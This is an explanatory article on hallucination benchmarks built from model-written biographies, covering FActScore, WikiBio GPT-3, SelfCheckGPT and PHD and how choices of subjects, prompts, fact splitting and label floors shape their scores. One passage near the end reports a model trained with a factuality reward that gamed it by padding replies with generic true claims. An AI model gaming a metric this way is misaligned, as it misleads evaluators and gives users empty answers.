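# Hallucination benchmarks built from model-written text about named people

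## What it means to test a model on named people without a source text

A language model can write a biography of a real person from the person's name alone, but the result often contains errors. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks (standard tests with fixed scoring) based on this task. They give a model a name and an instruction but no source text, then count the errors in its answer. These errors are usually called hallucinations, which are false or unsupported factual statements that a model presents as true.

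Ilse Varnholt is a person invented for this example. Given the prompt "Tell me a bio of Ilse Varnholt", a model returns three sentences: "Ilse Varnholt is a Danish marine biologist. She grew up in Aarhus and took her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen. She works on cold-water corals and won the Crafoord Prize in 2004." If Varnholt really grew up in Odense and never won the prize, then four of the six short statements in the answer are true (her nationality, profession, doctorate and research subject) and two are false.

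*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) calls a statement of this size an atomic fact, meaning a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. An answer's factual precision is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports. In Varnholt's biography the source supports four of six, so the factual precision is 67%. The grader is the person or model that decides whether the source supports a statement. If the model had replied that it had no information about Varnholt, that reply would be an abstention, which *FACTSCORE* leaves out of the average.

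Researchers disagree about what hallucination covers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They want "I don't know" counted separately because, unlike a confident falsehood, it warns the reader. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and a factual error as output that conflicts with the world. If Varnholt changed employers after the model's training ended, a biography naming the old employer would be a factual error but not a hallucination. Benchmarks on named people rarely separate the two, because graders usually can't search the training data. They measure factual error relative to whatever source the grader consults.

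### Errors against a document and errors from memory

Early hallucination tests mostly compared a model's summary with a reference text, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) recount in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. The grader only had to check whether the text supported each statement in the summary. Bang and colleagues call a failure on this check an intrinsic hallucination. They call a hallucination extrinsic when the input can neither support nor refute it, and they note that this kind is harder to check because the relevant truth could be anywhere in the training data. Varnholt's prize is extrinsic because nothing in the prompt mentions prizes.

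A model that does well when answering from a supplied document may do badly when answering from memory, and vice versa. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, scored the same models on both tasks, using short factual questions for the memory task. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% with a document and 30.7% from memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The team kept only memory questions that were hard for a set of open models, so the percentages are not comparable across the two tasks, but the reversal in the two models' ranking is still meaningful.

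The evidence on how much more often models err without a document is weaker. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, converted several existing datasets to one format and reported that annotators had marked 22.7% of words as hallucinated in biographies written without a source, and 4.1% in answers to questions about a supplied text. But Huang and Lane point out that the datasets also differ in their annotation rules and in the models that wrote the answers. Among the summarization datasets alone, the share of hallucinated words ranges from 3% to nearly 47%. The gap between biographies and document-based answers therefore does not measure how much the lack of a document increases errors.

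### Two senses of "reference-free"

The term "reference-free" has two meanings in this literature. Reference-free generation is the task of writing from a name and an instruction, with no source text. Reference-free detection is a way of finding the errors afterwards. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the label to methods that use no external evidence and estimate reliability from the model itself. One such method, introduced in *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), draws further answers to the same prompt and looks for disagreement. If one biography of Varnholt places her childhood in Aarhus, but two others place it in Odense and Aalborg, the statement about Aarhus is suspect.

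Most benchmarks on named people are reference-free only in the first sense. Someone still needs evidence from outside the model to establish which statements are false. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, describe the detectors they test as reference-free, but score them against labels derived from Wikipedia. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, has models write his biography and marks the errors himself. Other graders use web searches.

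A benchmark still needs outside evidence, because a model's answers can agree with each other and be false. A model might wrongly place Varnholt in Aarhus every time, for example. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their detector targets errors that vary from one draw to the next and does not help where a model is systematically wrong. Outside labels expose these consistent errors, but they also bring in the mistakes and gaps of their source, so a detector that never consults Wikipedia can still lose points where Wikipedia is incomplete.

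### From a name to a score

Building one of these benchmarks takes five steps: choosing the names, writing the prompt, sampling the answers, splitting them into units, and labeling each unit. A decision at any step can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

The most important decision in choosing names is how famous the people should be. Min and colleagues grouped people by how often they appear in training text, and ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% for the most frequent names to 16% for the rarest. Manakul and colleagues drew their subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in a Wikipedia dataset, to keep out very obscure ones, while Farquhar and colleagues looked for people with a Wikipedia page but without extensive biographies online. Because the two sets were chosen differently, a difference in error rate between them would be weak evidence about the models.

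The prompt "Tell me a bio of" does not specify how much the model should write or how sure it should be of what it includes. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses the same kind of task with a longer prompt, which tells the model to include only facts it is confident are correct and not to "pad with guesses". This wording can be expected to raise precision and shorten the biographies. Requested length also affects precision. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's precision fell from 94.5% to 90.5% when they requested about 500 words on each of 183 people instead of about 100.

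Sampling is the step where the model turns its word probabilities into text. Its main setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words.

How a grader splits a biography into facts affects its score, because the split sets the denominator. Varnholt's biography scores 67% on six atomic facts. A grader who separates "she won the Crafoord Prize" from "she won it in 2004" has seven facts, two of them false statements about a single invented prize, and the score drops to 57%. A grader who works by whole sentences finds one sentence in three free of error. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

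How a statement is labelled depends on the knowledge source, the material the grader checks it against. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a generated biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty correctly stated who directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's Wikipedia page does not mention the director, so a grader limited to that page marks the statement as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues also had people with full internet access label 786 facts from biographies. The automatic FActScore grader, which relied on one Wikipedia page per person, agreed with their labels on only 70% of the facts.

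Some researchers use other sources instead of an encyclopedia. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) checks a generated autobiography against the documented record of its subject's life. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) starts from facts already collected about 524 computer scientists, pairs each fact with the biography that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of that scientist, and estimates the share of pairs that are consistent. The usual check starts from the biography's claims, so an invented prize lowers factual precision. Here, the same prize may not change the share of consistent pairs if none of the collected facts concerns prizes.

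### Why the subjects are people

Biographies suit this kind of test because they consist largely of specific statements that a grader can look up, such as dates, places, employers and awards. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly for this reason, and also because a list of people can cover a range of nationalities, professions and degrees of fame, and Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. The range of fame is particularly useful because it lets researchers ask the same question about a head of state and a minor footballer, and see how errors increase when less has been written about the person.

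The choice also limits what the scores measure. Most people have no Wikipedia page, so a benchmark that needs one for its labels cannot include them. Monperrus presents his own case as closer to a query about an average individual, though a researcher with a public record of papers and software is still easier to write about than most people. The test excludes judgements of someone's character or the worth of their work, since no source settles them. Factual precision also doesn't measure what a biography omits, so a model that writes one safe sentence about Varnholt scores 100%.

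A model's error rate on people may also be a poor estimate of its error rate on other subjects. Zhao and colleagues ran the same length experiment on 140 topics that were not people, such as the Hendra virus, and GPT-4o's precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. At both lengths, its error rate on people was about three times as high.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns every candidate a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_i$ for the score of candidate $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of choosing it is

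$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has written "She grew up in" and has three candidates for the next word: Aarhus with a score of 2, Odense with 1 and Aalborg with 0. Dividing the scores by $T$ widens the gaps between them if $T$ is below 1 and narrows them if it is above 1.

| Temperature | Aarhus | Odense | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
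| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

At a temperature of 1, the model gets Varnholt's home town right in about a quarter of its draws. At 0.5, it does so in about one in nine. A temperature of 0 would make the formula divide by zero, so software instead picks the highest-scoring candidate every time, which is called greedy decoding. This gives the wrong answer, "Aarhus", on every run, and a reader who sees only that output cannot tell that the correct answer ranked second. Greedy decoding also selects each word without accounting for the words that follow, so the full text it produces is not always the most probable one.

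The effect of temperature depends on how far apart the scores are, which depends partly on how famous the person is. Manakul and colleagues contrast the openings "Lionel Messi is a" and "John Smith is a". After the first, a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" hardly any. After the second, the probabilities may be nearly equal, and the chosen word is likely to be wrong. If the scores for Varnholt's home town were 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 would raise the first only to 0.665, so about one draw in three would still name another town. A stable answer about an obscure person therefore requires a much lower temperature than one about Messi.

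Benchmark builders often sample from a model at two temperatures, a low one for the text they want to test and a high one to show how much the model's answers vary. Manakul and colleagues generated the passage under test at temperature 0, then drew 20 more at 1.0 to compare with it. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar method, with one answer generated at 0.1 to estimate the model's best answer and the rest at 1.

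### Ranking models and ranking detectors

Two kinds of benchmark use these biographies, and their scores measure different things. One kind, the model benchmark, ranks models by how often they err. Monperrus gave 29 models the same prompt and ranked them by the number of incorrect facts in each reply. Every new model has to write new text, so a fair comparison requires the same names, prompt, sampling, splitting and labelling. Some conditions, such as reply length, are hard to keep the same. The longest reply in his test was eight times the length of the shortest, so some models had far more room to make mistakes.

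A detector benchmark keeps the text fixed and ranks methods for finding the errors in it. Yeh and colleagues took 157 biographies that ChatGPT had already written and used 17 other models to compute how probable each word was. Their scores show how well five formulas separate false phrases from true ones in ChatGPT's text, but do not measure how often those 17 models would make errors in biographies they wrote themselves. A common measure is AUROC, which Farquhar and colleagues explain as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A detector no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

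Fixed text makes a detector benchmark easier to repeat because the labels remain usable after a company withdraws the model that wrote the text. Methods that compare several answers are an exception, because they need more answers from the same model, which someone must have saved. But fixed text contains only the errors of one model at one date, and a detector that catches the inventions of a 2023 chatbot may miss those of a later system.

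Builders of detector benchmarks can avoid model-written biographies by inserting the errors themselves. The 2022 dataset HaDes, for example, uses human-written text altered in this way. Manakul and colleagues object that altered text may not resemble the errors models make. Qiu and colleagues still chose to insert errors for their 2026 benchmark. They argue that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to annotate, while an inserted error comes with its exact location and the correct wording.

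## WikiBio GPT-3: 238 generated passages labelled sentence by sentence

WikiBio GPT-3 is a set of 238 short biographies that OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote, with a human label on each of their 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues built it in 2023 to test SelfCheckGPT, their method for finding false sentences by comparing several answers from one model. They needed text that a model had written freely, but the closest dataset then available, HaDes, consisted of human text with inserted errors.

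### Altered text in HaDes

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation*, made HaDes from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. They kept the first two sentences of each paragraph unchanged, then hid words at random in the rest and had BERT, an earlier language model that fills gaps in text, replace them. In one article on pension arrangements, employees paid no tax until they received their benefits at retirement, which the altered version changed to death.

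Four to six crowd workers then compared each of 12,719 new phrases with the original and judged whether the new phrase was a hallucination. Liu and colleagues kept the 10,954 phrases on which the workers reached a consensus.

Liu and colleagues first tried to label text that GPT-3 wrote freely, but their annotators had trouble agreeing without an original text to compare it with. Altering existing text solved this problem, but about 90% of the new phrases in the first rounds of labelling were hallucinations. The team therefore used a detection model to pick a more even selection and discarded many obvious cases, such as one date replacing another. The finished dataset is 54.5% hallucinations, a figure that reflects these choices, and the errors are substitutions made by BERT. *UHGEval* (2023) objects to HaDes, as Manakul and colleagues do, because such errors differ from those in a model's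 free output.

HaDes also could not supply the further answers to the same prompt that SelfCheckGPT needs, because an altered Wikipedia paragraph has no prompt.

### The passages and their labels

The names come from WikiBio, an older collection of opening paragraphs and fact tables from Wikipedia biographies. Manakul and colleagues ranked its test articles by paragraph length and drew 238 at random from the longest fifth. They gave each name to text-davinci-003, the strongest GPT-3 model of the time, with the prompt "This is a Wikipedia passage about" followed by the name. They set the temperature to 0 and used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and then picks one. The generated passages average eight sentences.

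Annotators could check every passage against its subject's Wikipedia article, whereas Liu and colleagues' pilot had no text to check against. The annotators gave each sentence one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Value | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The information is correct | 0 | 516 | 27.0% |
| Minor inaccurate | Some information is false, but the sentence is about the subject | 0.5 | 631 | 33.1% |
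| Major inaccurate | The whole sentence is invented and unrelated to the subject | 1 | 761 | 39.9% |

Nearly three sentences in four therefore contain an error. The middle label is broad, since a sentence with five correct details and one wrong date gets the same 0.5 as a sentence with one correct detail and five wrong ones. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest atomic facts as a finer unit.

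Two people labelled 201 of the sentences independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.595 for the three labels and 0.748 when the two kinds of inaccuracy counted as one. They therefore agreed much more on whether a sentence was inaccurate than on how inaccurate it was. If the 201 sentences have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset, these values correspond to agreement on about 73% and 90% of them.

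When the two annotators disagreed, Manakul and colleagues kept the worse label, so a sentence that one called accurate and the other called minor inaccurate counts as false. This rule could have affected the true-or-false label of only about 20 sentences, or 1% of the dataset. It matters more that the other 1,707 sentences had only one annotator each, because at the same rate of disagreement, a second annotator would have disputed about 170 of those labels.

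### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

SelfCheckGPT compares every sentence of the original passage with each of 20 further passages that GPT-3 wrote at a temperature of 1.0. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison. The most accurate one, the prompt variant, shows a language model one of the further passages and one sentence, and asks whether the passage supports the sentence. An answer of "yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With $x_i^n$ for the value that sentence $i$ gets against passage $n$, and $N$ for the number of passages, the score of the sentence is the average

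$$S_{\text{Prompt}}(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

For example, the invented biography of Ilse Varnholt contains the sentence "She grew up in Aarhus and took her doctorate at the University of Copenhagen." Suppose there are five further passages instead of 20. Two repeat both details and get a value of 0. Two place her childhood in other towns and one does not mention it, so these three get a value of 1. The sentence's score is the average, 0.6. If all five passages say she won the Crafoord Prize, the sentence about the prize scores 0 even though she never won it.

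The fifth passage counts against the sentence because the question is whether each passage supports it. A biography that leaves out Varnholt's childhood raises the score as much as one that contradicts it, so a true detail that few biographies would mention can look invented. Another variant uses a smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. It discards the "neutral" verdict and compares only implication and contradiction. The variant that needs the least computation counts words and treats a sentence as suspect if one of its words rarely appears in the other passages.

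The prompt variant needs 38,160 answers for the whole dataset, which Manakul and colleagues estimated would cost about $20 with ChatGPT and $200 with GPT-3. Their main results use ChatGPT, so they are not strictly a test of GPT-3 checking its own passages. In a smaller run with four further passages per name, the two models gave the same answer 82% of the time. The scores from ChatGPT's answers were slightly closer to the human labels.

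### Scores against chance

A detector scores the sentences, ranks them from most to least suspect, and flags those above a cutoff the user picks. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the detector flags. Lowering the cutoff raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes precision over all levels of recall, and a perfect detector gets 100.

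Random guessing scores 72.96 on this measure because 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences in WikiBio GPT-3 are false. If the sentences are ranked at random, the flagged ones contain the same share of false sentences as the whole dataset, whatever the cutoff. Manakul and colleagues also measured how well each method finds true sentences, where guessing scores 27.04.

A harder test leaves out the 32 passages in which GPT-3 invented everything, because the false sentences there are easy to find. In the remaining passages, detectors have to find only the major inaccuracies. These occur in 485 of the 1,632 sentences, so random guessing would score 29.72.

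| Method | False sentences | True sentences | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 72.96 | 27.04 | 29.72 |
| GPT-3's probability for the least likely word | 87.51 | 50.46 | 35.88 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 85.63 | 58.47 | 41.04 |
| SelfCheckGPT, implication model | 92.50 | 66.08 | 45.17 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 93.42 | 67.09 | 53.19 |
| Prompt variant with the Wikipedia paragraph in place of GPT-3's further passages | 93.59 | 73.11 | 65.26 |

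The prompt variant's 93.42 is the best-known result on this dataset, about 20 points above guessing. On the harder test, the same method scores 53.19, about 23 points above guessing. Scores on false sentences (first column) have little room to rise, so giving the checker the subject's real Wikipedia paragraph (last row) adds only 0.17 points there, compared with 12 on the harder test. From the first column alone, a reader would conclude that comparing GPT-3's answers with each other works as well as looking the person up.

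### How the share of false sentences changes a score

Suppose a detector flags 90% of false sentences and 20% of true ones. If 730 of 1,000 sentences are false, it flags 657 false and 54 true sentences, for a precision of 92%. If 217 of 1,000 are false, it flags 195 false and 157 true sentences, and its precision is 55%, although it is equally good at telling false from true in both cases.

In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) built the FavaMultiSamples dataset for methods that compare several answers. It contains 460 answers from ChatGPT and Llama 2 to varied questions, and 21.7% of its 5,660 sentences are false. Sawczyn and colleagues ran SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant on both datasets, with Llama 3.1 70B as the checker. The variant scored 93.60 at finding false sentences in WikiBio GPT-3 and 46.91 in FavaMultiSamples.

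The floor accounts for much of this drop but probably not all of it. True sentences are the rarer class in WikiBio GPT-3, at 27.0%, and false ones are rarer in FavaMultiSamples, so the floors for finding the rarer class are close. The method scored 74.30 at this on WikiBio GPT-3 and 46.91 on FavaMultiSamples, which suggests that it separates true from false less well on the newer dataset. The datasets also differ in their subjects and in the models that wrote the text. One of the models was no longer available, so Sawczyn and colleagues drew the further answers for its passages from a later version.

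Ignoring the score from guessing can also make a failure look like a success. *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on WikiBio GPT-3 and on 998 solutions that GPT-4o wrote to problems from a mathematics competition. It reports that the detectors stay reliable at finding wrong solutions, with scores of 85 to 96, but do badly at recognizing correct ones. However, 861 of the 998 solutions are wrong, so guessing scores 86.3 at finding them. SelfCheckGPT's word-count variant scored 85.69, which is no better than chance. The drop in scores for recognizing correct text is also smaller than it looks, because guessing scores 27.0 on WikiBio GPT-3 but only 13.7 on the mathematics solutions. GPT-4o, asked to reason before answering, scored 74.95 on the former and 30.58 on the latter, which is 48 and 17 points above guessing. The detectors do have a weakness in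 mathematics, but it affects their detection of wrong solutions as well as correct ones.

Muhammed and colleagues advise comparing methods with each other instead of reading the scores as absolute levels. But their table of label counts for WikiBio GPT-3 swaps the counts for minor-inaccurate and accurate sentences, so a floor calculated from it would be 66.9 instead of 73.0.

Sawczyn and colleagues also warn that a detector which gives every sentence the same score can get a high area under the curve. This happens if the software joins the points on the curve with straight lines. Such a detector can only flag every sentence, with a precision of 73%, or flag none, which by convention has a precision of 100%. A straight line between these two points gives an area of 86.5 on WikiBio GPT-3, higher than the word-count variant's.

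AUROC avoids the floor problem because random guessing scores 0.5 whatever the share of false items. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses it for this reason to compare 22 detection methods on six datasets with different shares of errors. Someone who has to check every flagged sentence still needs to know the precision, though, because it shows what share of those sentences will turn out to be true.

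### PHD and the choice of subjects

In *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection*, Yang, Sun and Wan (2023) criticized WikiBio GPT-3 for using topics on which the model is prone to hallucinate. They wanted subjects from many domains and errors that a model makes naturally. Their alternative, PHD, covers people and any other kind of entity with a Wikipedia article, including a hockey league, a band and the history of Jordan.

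The 300 entities came from three ranges of Google result counts, 100 from each. The counts served as a rough measure of how much text about an entity was in ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT wrote a brief Wikipedia article on each entity at temperature 0. Three annotators, who had passed a test that seven other candidates failed, checked the articles against Wikipedia, then the wider web. They labelled a whole passage false if it contained even one minor error or a claim they could not verify.

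| Google results | False passages per 100 |
|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 14 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 24 |
| Fewer than 100,000 | 40 |

The criticism only partly fits WikiBio GPT-3. Manakul and colleagues selected long articles to avoid very obscure subjects, while Yang and colleagues sought out little-known entities to get more errors. Yet Yang and colleagues found at least 200 false passages among the 238 in the older dataset, or 84%, compared with 40% in their own least-known group. The two datasets also differ in the generating model, the length requested and the kinds of subject, so the choice of names alone cannot explain the gap.

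The errors PHD gets by choosing little-known names are natural, because nobody asked ChatGPT to make a mistake or edited its text afterwards. This is an advantage over HaDes. However, the mix of true and false passages is artificial. PHD's overall error rate is 26% (78 false passages in 300) only because its three groups are the same size. If 80% of users' questions concerned the best-known group, 15% the middle one and 5% the least-known, the rate would be about 17%. The rates within the groups are therefore more informative than the total, but even these depend on search counts, which change over time and can include pages about other people with the same name.

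The share of false items also distorts Yang and colleagues' detector results. They kept 200 passages from WikiBio GPT-3, all of them false, and reported the percentage each method flagged. Their own method, which turns a passage into a question and tests whether the model answers with the right entity, flagged 74.2%. Because the test included no true passages, a rule that calls every passage false would score 100%.

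Yang and colleagues then tuned a cutoff for one variant of SelfCheckGPT on WikiBio GPT-3 and applied it to PHD. The variant flagged 97.4% of the false passages, but only 26.0% of the passages it flagged were false, the same share as in PHD as a whole. Yang and colleagues attribute this result to the change of generating model. A simpler explanation is that they tuned the cutoff on the 200 false passages, where the best cutoff flags everything.

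### Newer checkers on GPT-3's text

OpenAI has since retired text-davinci-003, but the dataset includes the 20 further passages for each name, so researchers can still run SelfCheckGPT on it with any model as the checker. Muhammed and colleagues got 92.85 with Llama 3.1 8B, 94.00 with GPT-4o, and 94.14 when GPT-4o reasoned first, all within a point of the 93.42 that ChatGPT reached in 2023. Scores for finding true sentences rose more, from 67.09 with ChatGPT to 74.95 with GPT-4o.

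Scores on false sentences may have little room to rise. GPT-4o already scores slightly above the 93.59 that ChatGPT reached when given the real Wikipedia paragraph, and some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, most of which rest on one person's judgement. A half-point difference between two new detectors is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) used the same passages to test a method that needs less computation. The method turns names, dates and other key details into questions, which a model answers using only what it learned in training. It flags a detail as suspect if the answer doesn't match the passage or the model gives it with low confidence. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answering, the method scored 86 and 85 respectively, against 92 and 90 for SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant with the same models. SelfCheckGPT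 tests whether GPT-3 was consistent about a person, while the new method tests whether a different model produces the same details, so it can flag a true sentence only because Llama never learned the fact.

Researchers who repeatedly use one small dataset risk tuning their detectors to it. WikiBio GPT-3 has no separate training portion, and Sawczyn and colleagues criticize an earlier method whose developers adjusted six settings on the same passages they used to report results. Sawczyn and colleagues say it is also wrong to choose a cutoff this way, but in one of their own experiments they used the cutoffs that had worked best on this dataset.

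Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a newer model, to correct GPT-3's passages from memory and then to compare the results with the subjects' Wikipedia biographies. GPT-4o found support there for only 23% of the corrected sentences when it corrected the passages without hints, and for 31% when it was given a list of the suspected false facts. A sentence can be true without appearing in the biography, so these figures probably understate GPT-4o's accuracy, but they suggest that it could not repair most of the passages by itself.

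These results don't measure how often a current model makes mistakes in the biographies it writes, or how well SelfCheckGPT would find errors that a newer model repeats across its answers. Yang and colleagues found early examples of such errors in ChatGPT's passages on well-known subjects. ChatGPT gave the number of teams in the National Hockey League as 31, which was correct until another team joined in 2021.

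Kim and colleagues measured this weakness using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B to short factual questions. They rephrased each question up to 30 times to separate errors that at least one rephrasing corrected from confident errors that persisted through every rephrasing. When the models could say "I don't know", seven uncertainty-based detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, missed on average 50% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones. Results varied widely between detectors, and persistent errors were only 4% of all wrong answers in that condition. The detectors also gave their highest hallucination scores to answers in which the model admitted uncertainty, so a detector can do well on a benchmark by flagging answers that already warn the reader.

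Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a larger failure on two datasets of freely generated answers, where methods that need no labelled training examples, including SelfCheckGPT with the implication model, had an AUROC close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Those datasets contain answers to questions, many of them based on supplied documents, so the result does not show that SelfCheckGPT would fail on new biographies. Testing that would require new passages from a current model, with new labels.

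## FActScore: biographies of 183 people split into single facts

FActScore measures how accurately models write biographies. Min and colleagues published it in 2023, the same year as WikiBio GPT-3, and the models they tested included text-davinci-003, which wrote the WikiBio GPT-3 passages. Unlike WikiBio GPT-3, FActScore ranks models instead of detectors. It also scores atomic facts instead of sentences, so it doesn't need a broad middle label such as "minor inaccurate".

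Researchers use the name FActScore for a formula, two lists of people, and a program that grades biographies automatically. Later studies often use only one of these, so two FActScores may not be comparable.

### Choosing the people and collecting the biographies

Min and colleagues took people from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and kept only those with a Wikipedia page. They sorted them into five levels of fame and four world regions, then sampled 183 people evenly from the 20 resulting groups, about nine from each. They measured fame by how often the person occurs in Wikipedia or how many views the person's page received, whichever was larger. The levels range from counts below 100 to counts of 100,000 or more.

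Because of the even sampling, little-known people count as much toward the average as famous ones. As with PHD, the average therefore does not estimate accuracy on the questions users ask.

Min and colleagues gave three commercial systems, InstructGPT (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each name. PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine, so only the other two wrote without search results. Min and colleagues then used rules to find and remove abstentions. Their percentages work out to 26 abstentions among ChatGPT's 183 replies, 17 among PerplexityAI's and one among InstructGPT's.

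### Splitting and labelling

InstructGPT first split every sentence into atomic facts. Human annotators then revised the splits, dividing facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

A second group of annotators, freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, labelled the facts. They could search all of English Wikipedia but could not use other sources or their own knowledge. They marked a fact "supported" if Wikipedia showed it to be correct, "not supported" if Wikipedia contradicted it or contained no evidence for it, and "irrelevant" if it did not belong in the biography, whether or not it was true.

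One sentence about the television appearances of Ylona Garcia produced eight facts.

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been in several TV shows | Supported |
| One of them was *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a TV show | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| *Annika PINTAsera* is a TV show | Irrelevant |
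| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show | Irrelevant |

Four of the eight facts are supported, so the sentence scores 50%. The two irrelevant facts may well be true, but they don't belong in the biography if Garcia was never in those shows. Annotators also used the "irrelevant" label for text about the wrong person, such as a biography of John Estes that described the actor William Estes.

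The labelling cost $4 per biography, or about $2,000 for the 505 biographies that remained after the abstentions. Only 10% of the work had two annotators instead of one. They agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. If the facts they both labelled have the same mix of labels as the rest, these rates correspond to a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. The annotators of WikiBio GPT-3 reached 0.595 with three labels. Smaller units probably made agreement easier, although the label definitions also differ.

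### The formula and its assumptions

For a biography $y$ with the list of atomic facts $A_y$ and a knowledge source $C$, factual precision is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 otherwise. The score of a model $M$ is the average over all prompts $x$ that it answers:

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\right]$$

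Each biography counts equally in this average, whatever its length. Suppose a model writes one biography with 9 of 10 facts supported and another with 25 of 50. Its score is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, although the source supports only 57% of the 60 facts.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula:

1. Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact.
2. All facts in a biography are equally important.
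3. The information in the source does not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions "to a reasonable degree", but all three sometimes fail.

Min and colleagues examined the cases where two annotators disagreed, and attributed 21% to mistakes and about 70% to facts that people could reasonably judge either way. For example, the title of one Wikipedia article calls Gerhard Fischer an inventor, but he brought the metal detector to market and did not invent it. Annotators also had to decide whether producing one music video made Chadwick Boseman a producer. The annotators agreed often, so such cases are uncommon in biographies.

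The assumption of equal importance fails more often. Two of the four supported facts in the sentence about Garcia describe *ASAP* rather than her. In one of the examples Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT of how to split text, one clause about NASA's selection of the astronaut Michael Collins becomes five facts, each repeating the one before and usually adding a detail. A clause like this would count as five supported facts if it were true, and could count as five unsupported facts if the model invented it.

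*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that a model's FActScore depends on the method used to split its text into facts. With one method, the original claims supported only 86% of the smaller claims made from them, so a grader using that method would score a model partly on statements it never made.

A model can also exploit the equal weighting of facts. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is a human would get a perfect score. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior in a model trained with a reward for supported claims. Asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then made general statements about garden designers, such as that they consider the climate. The reply scored 0.93 on the factuality part of the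 reward, where the maximum is just under 1.

The 2023 annotators would have labelled these remarks irrelevant, and the formula would have counted them as failures. Automatic graders that only check whether a claim is true do not penalize irrelevance. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, measured precision fell by 4 to 7 points for models that wrote long biographies. The real effect is probably smaller, because human checkers agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

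Several researchers have proposed dropping equal weighting. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) introduces metrics that account for a claim's importance and tests them on biographies from FActScore. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that a flat list of true-or-false checks cannot represent how facts are ordered or grouped, or what is missing. Min and colleagues give an example of missing information in a biography of Mary I of England, which says that she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it, and still has high factual precision.

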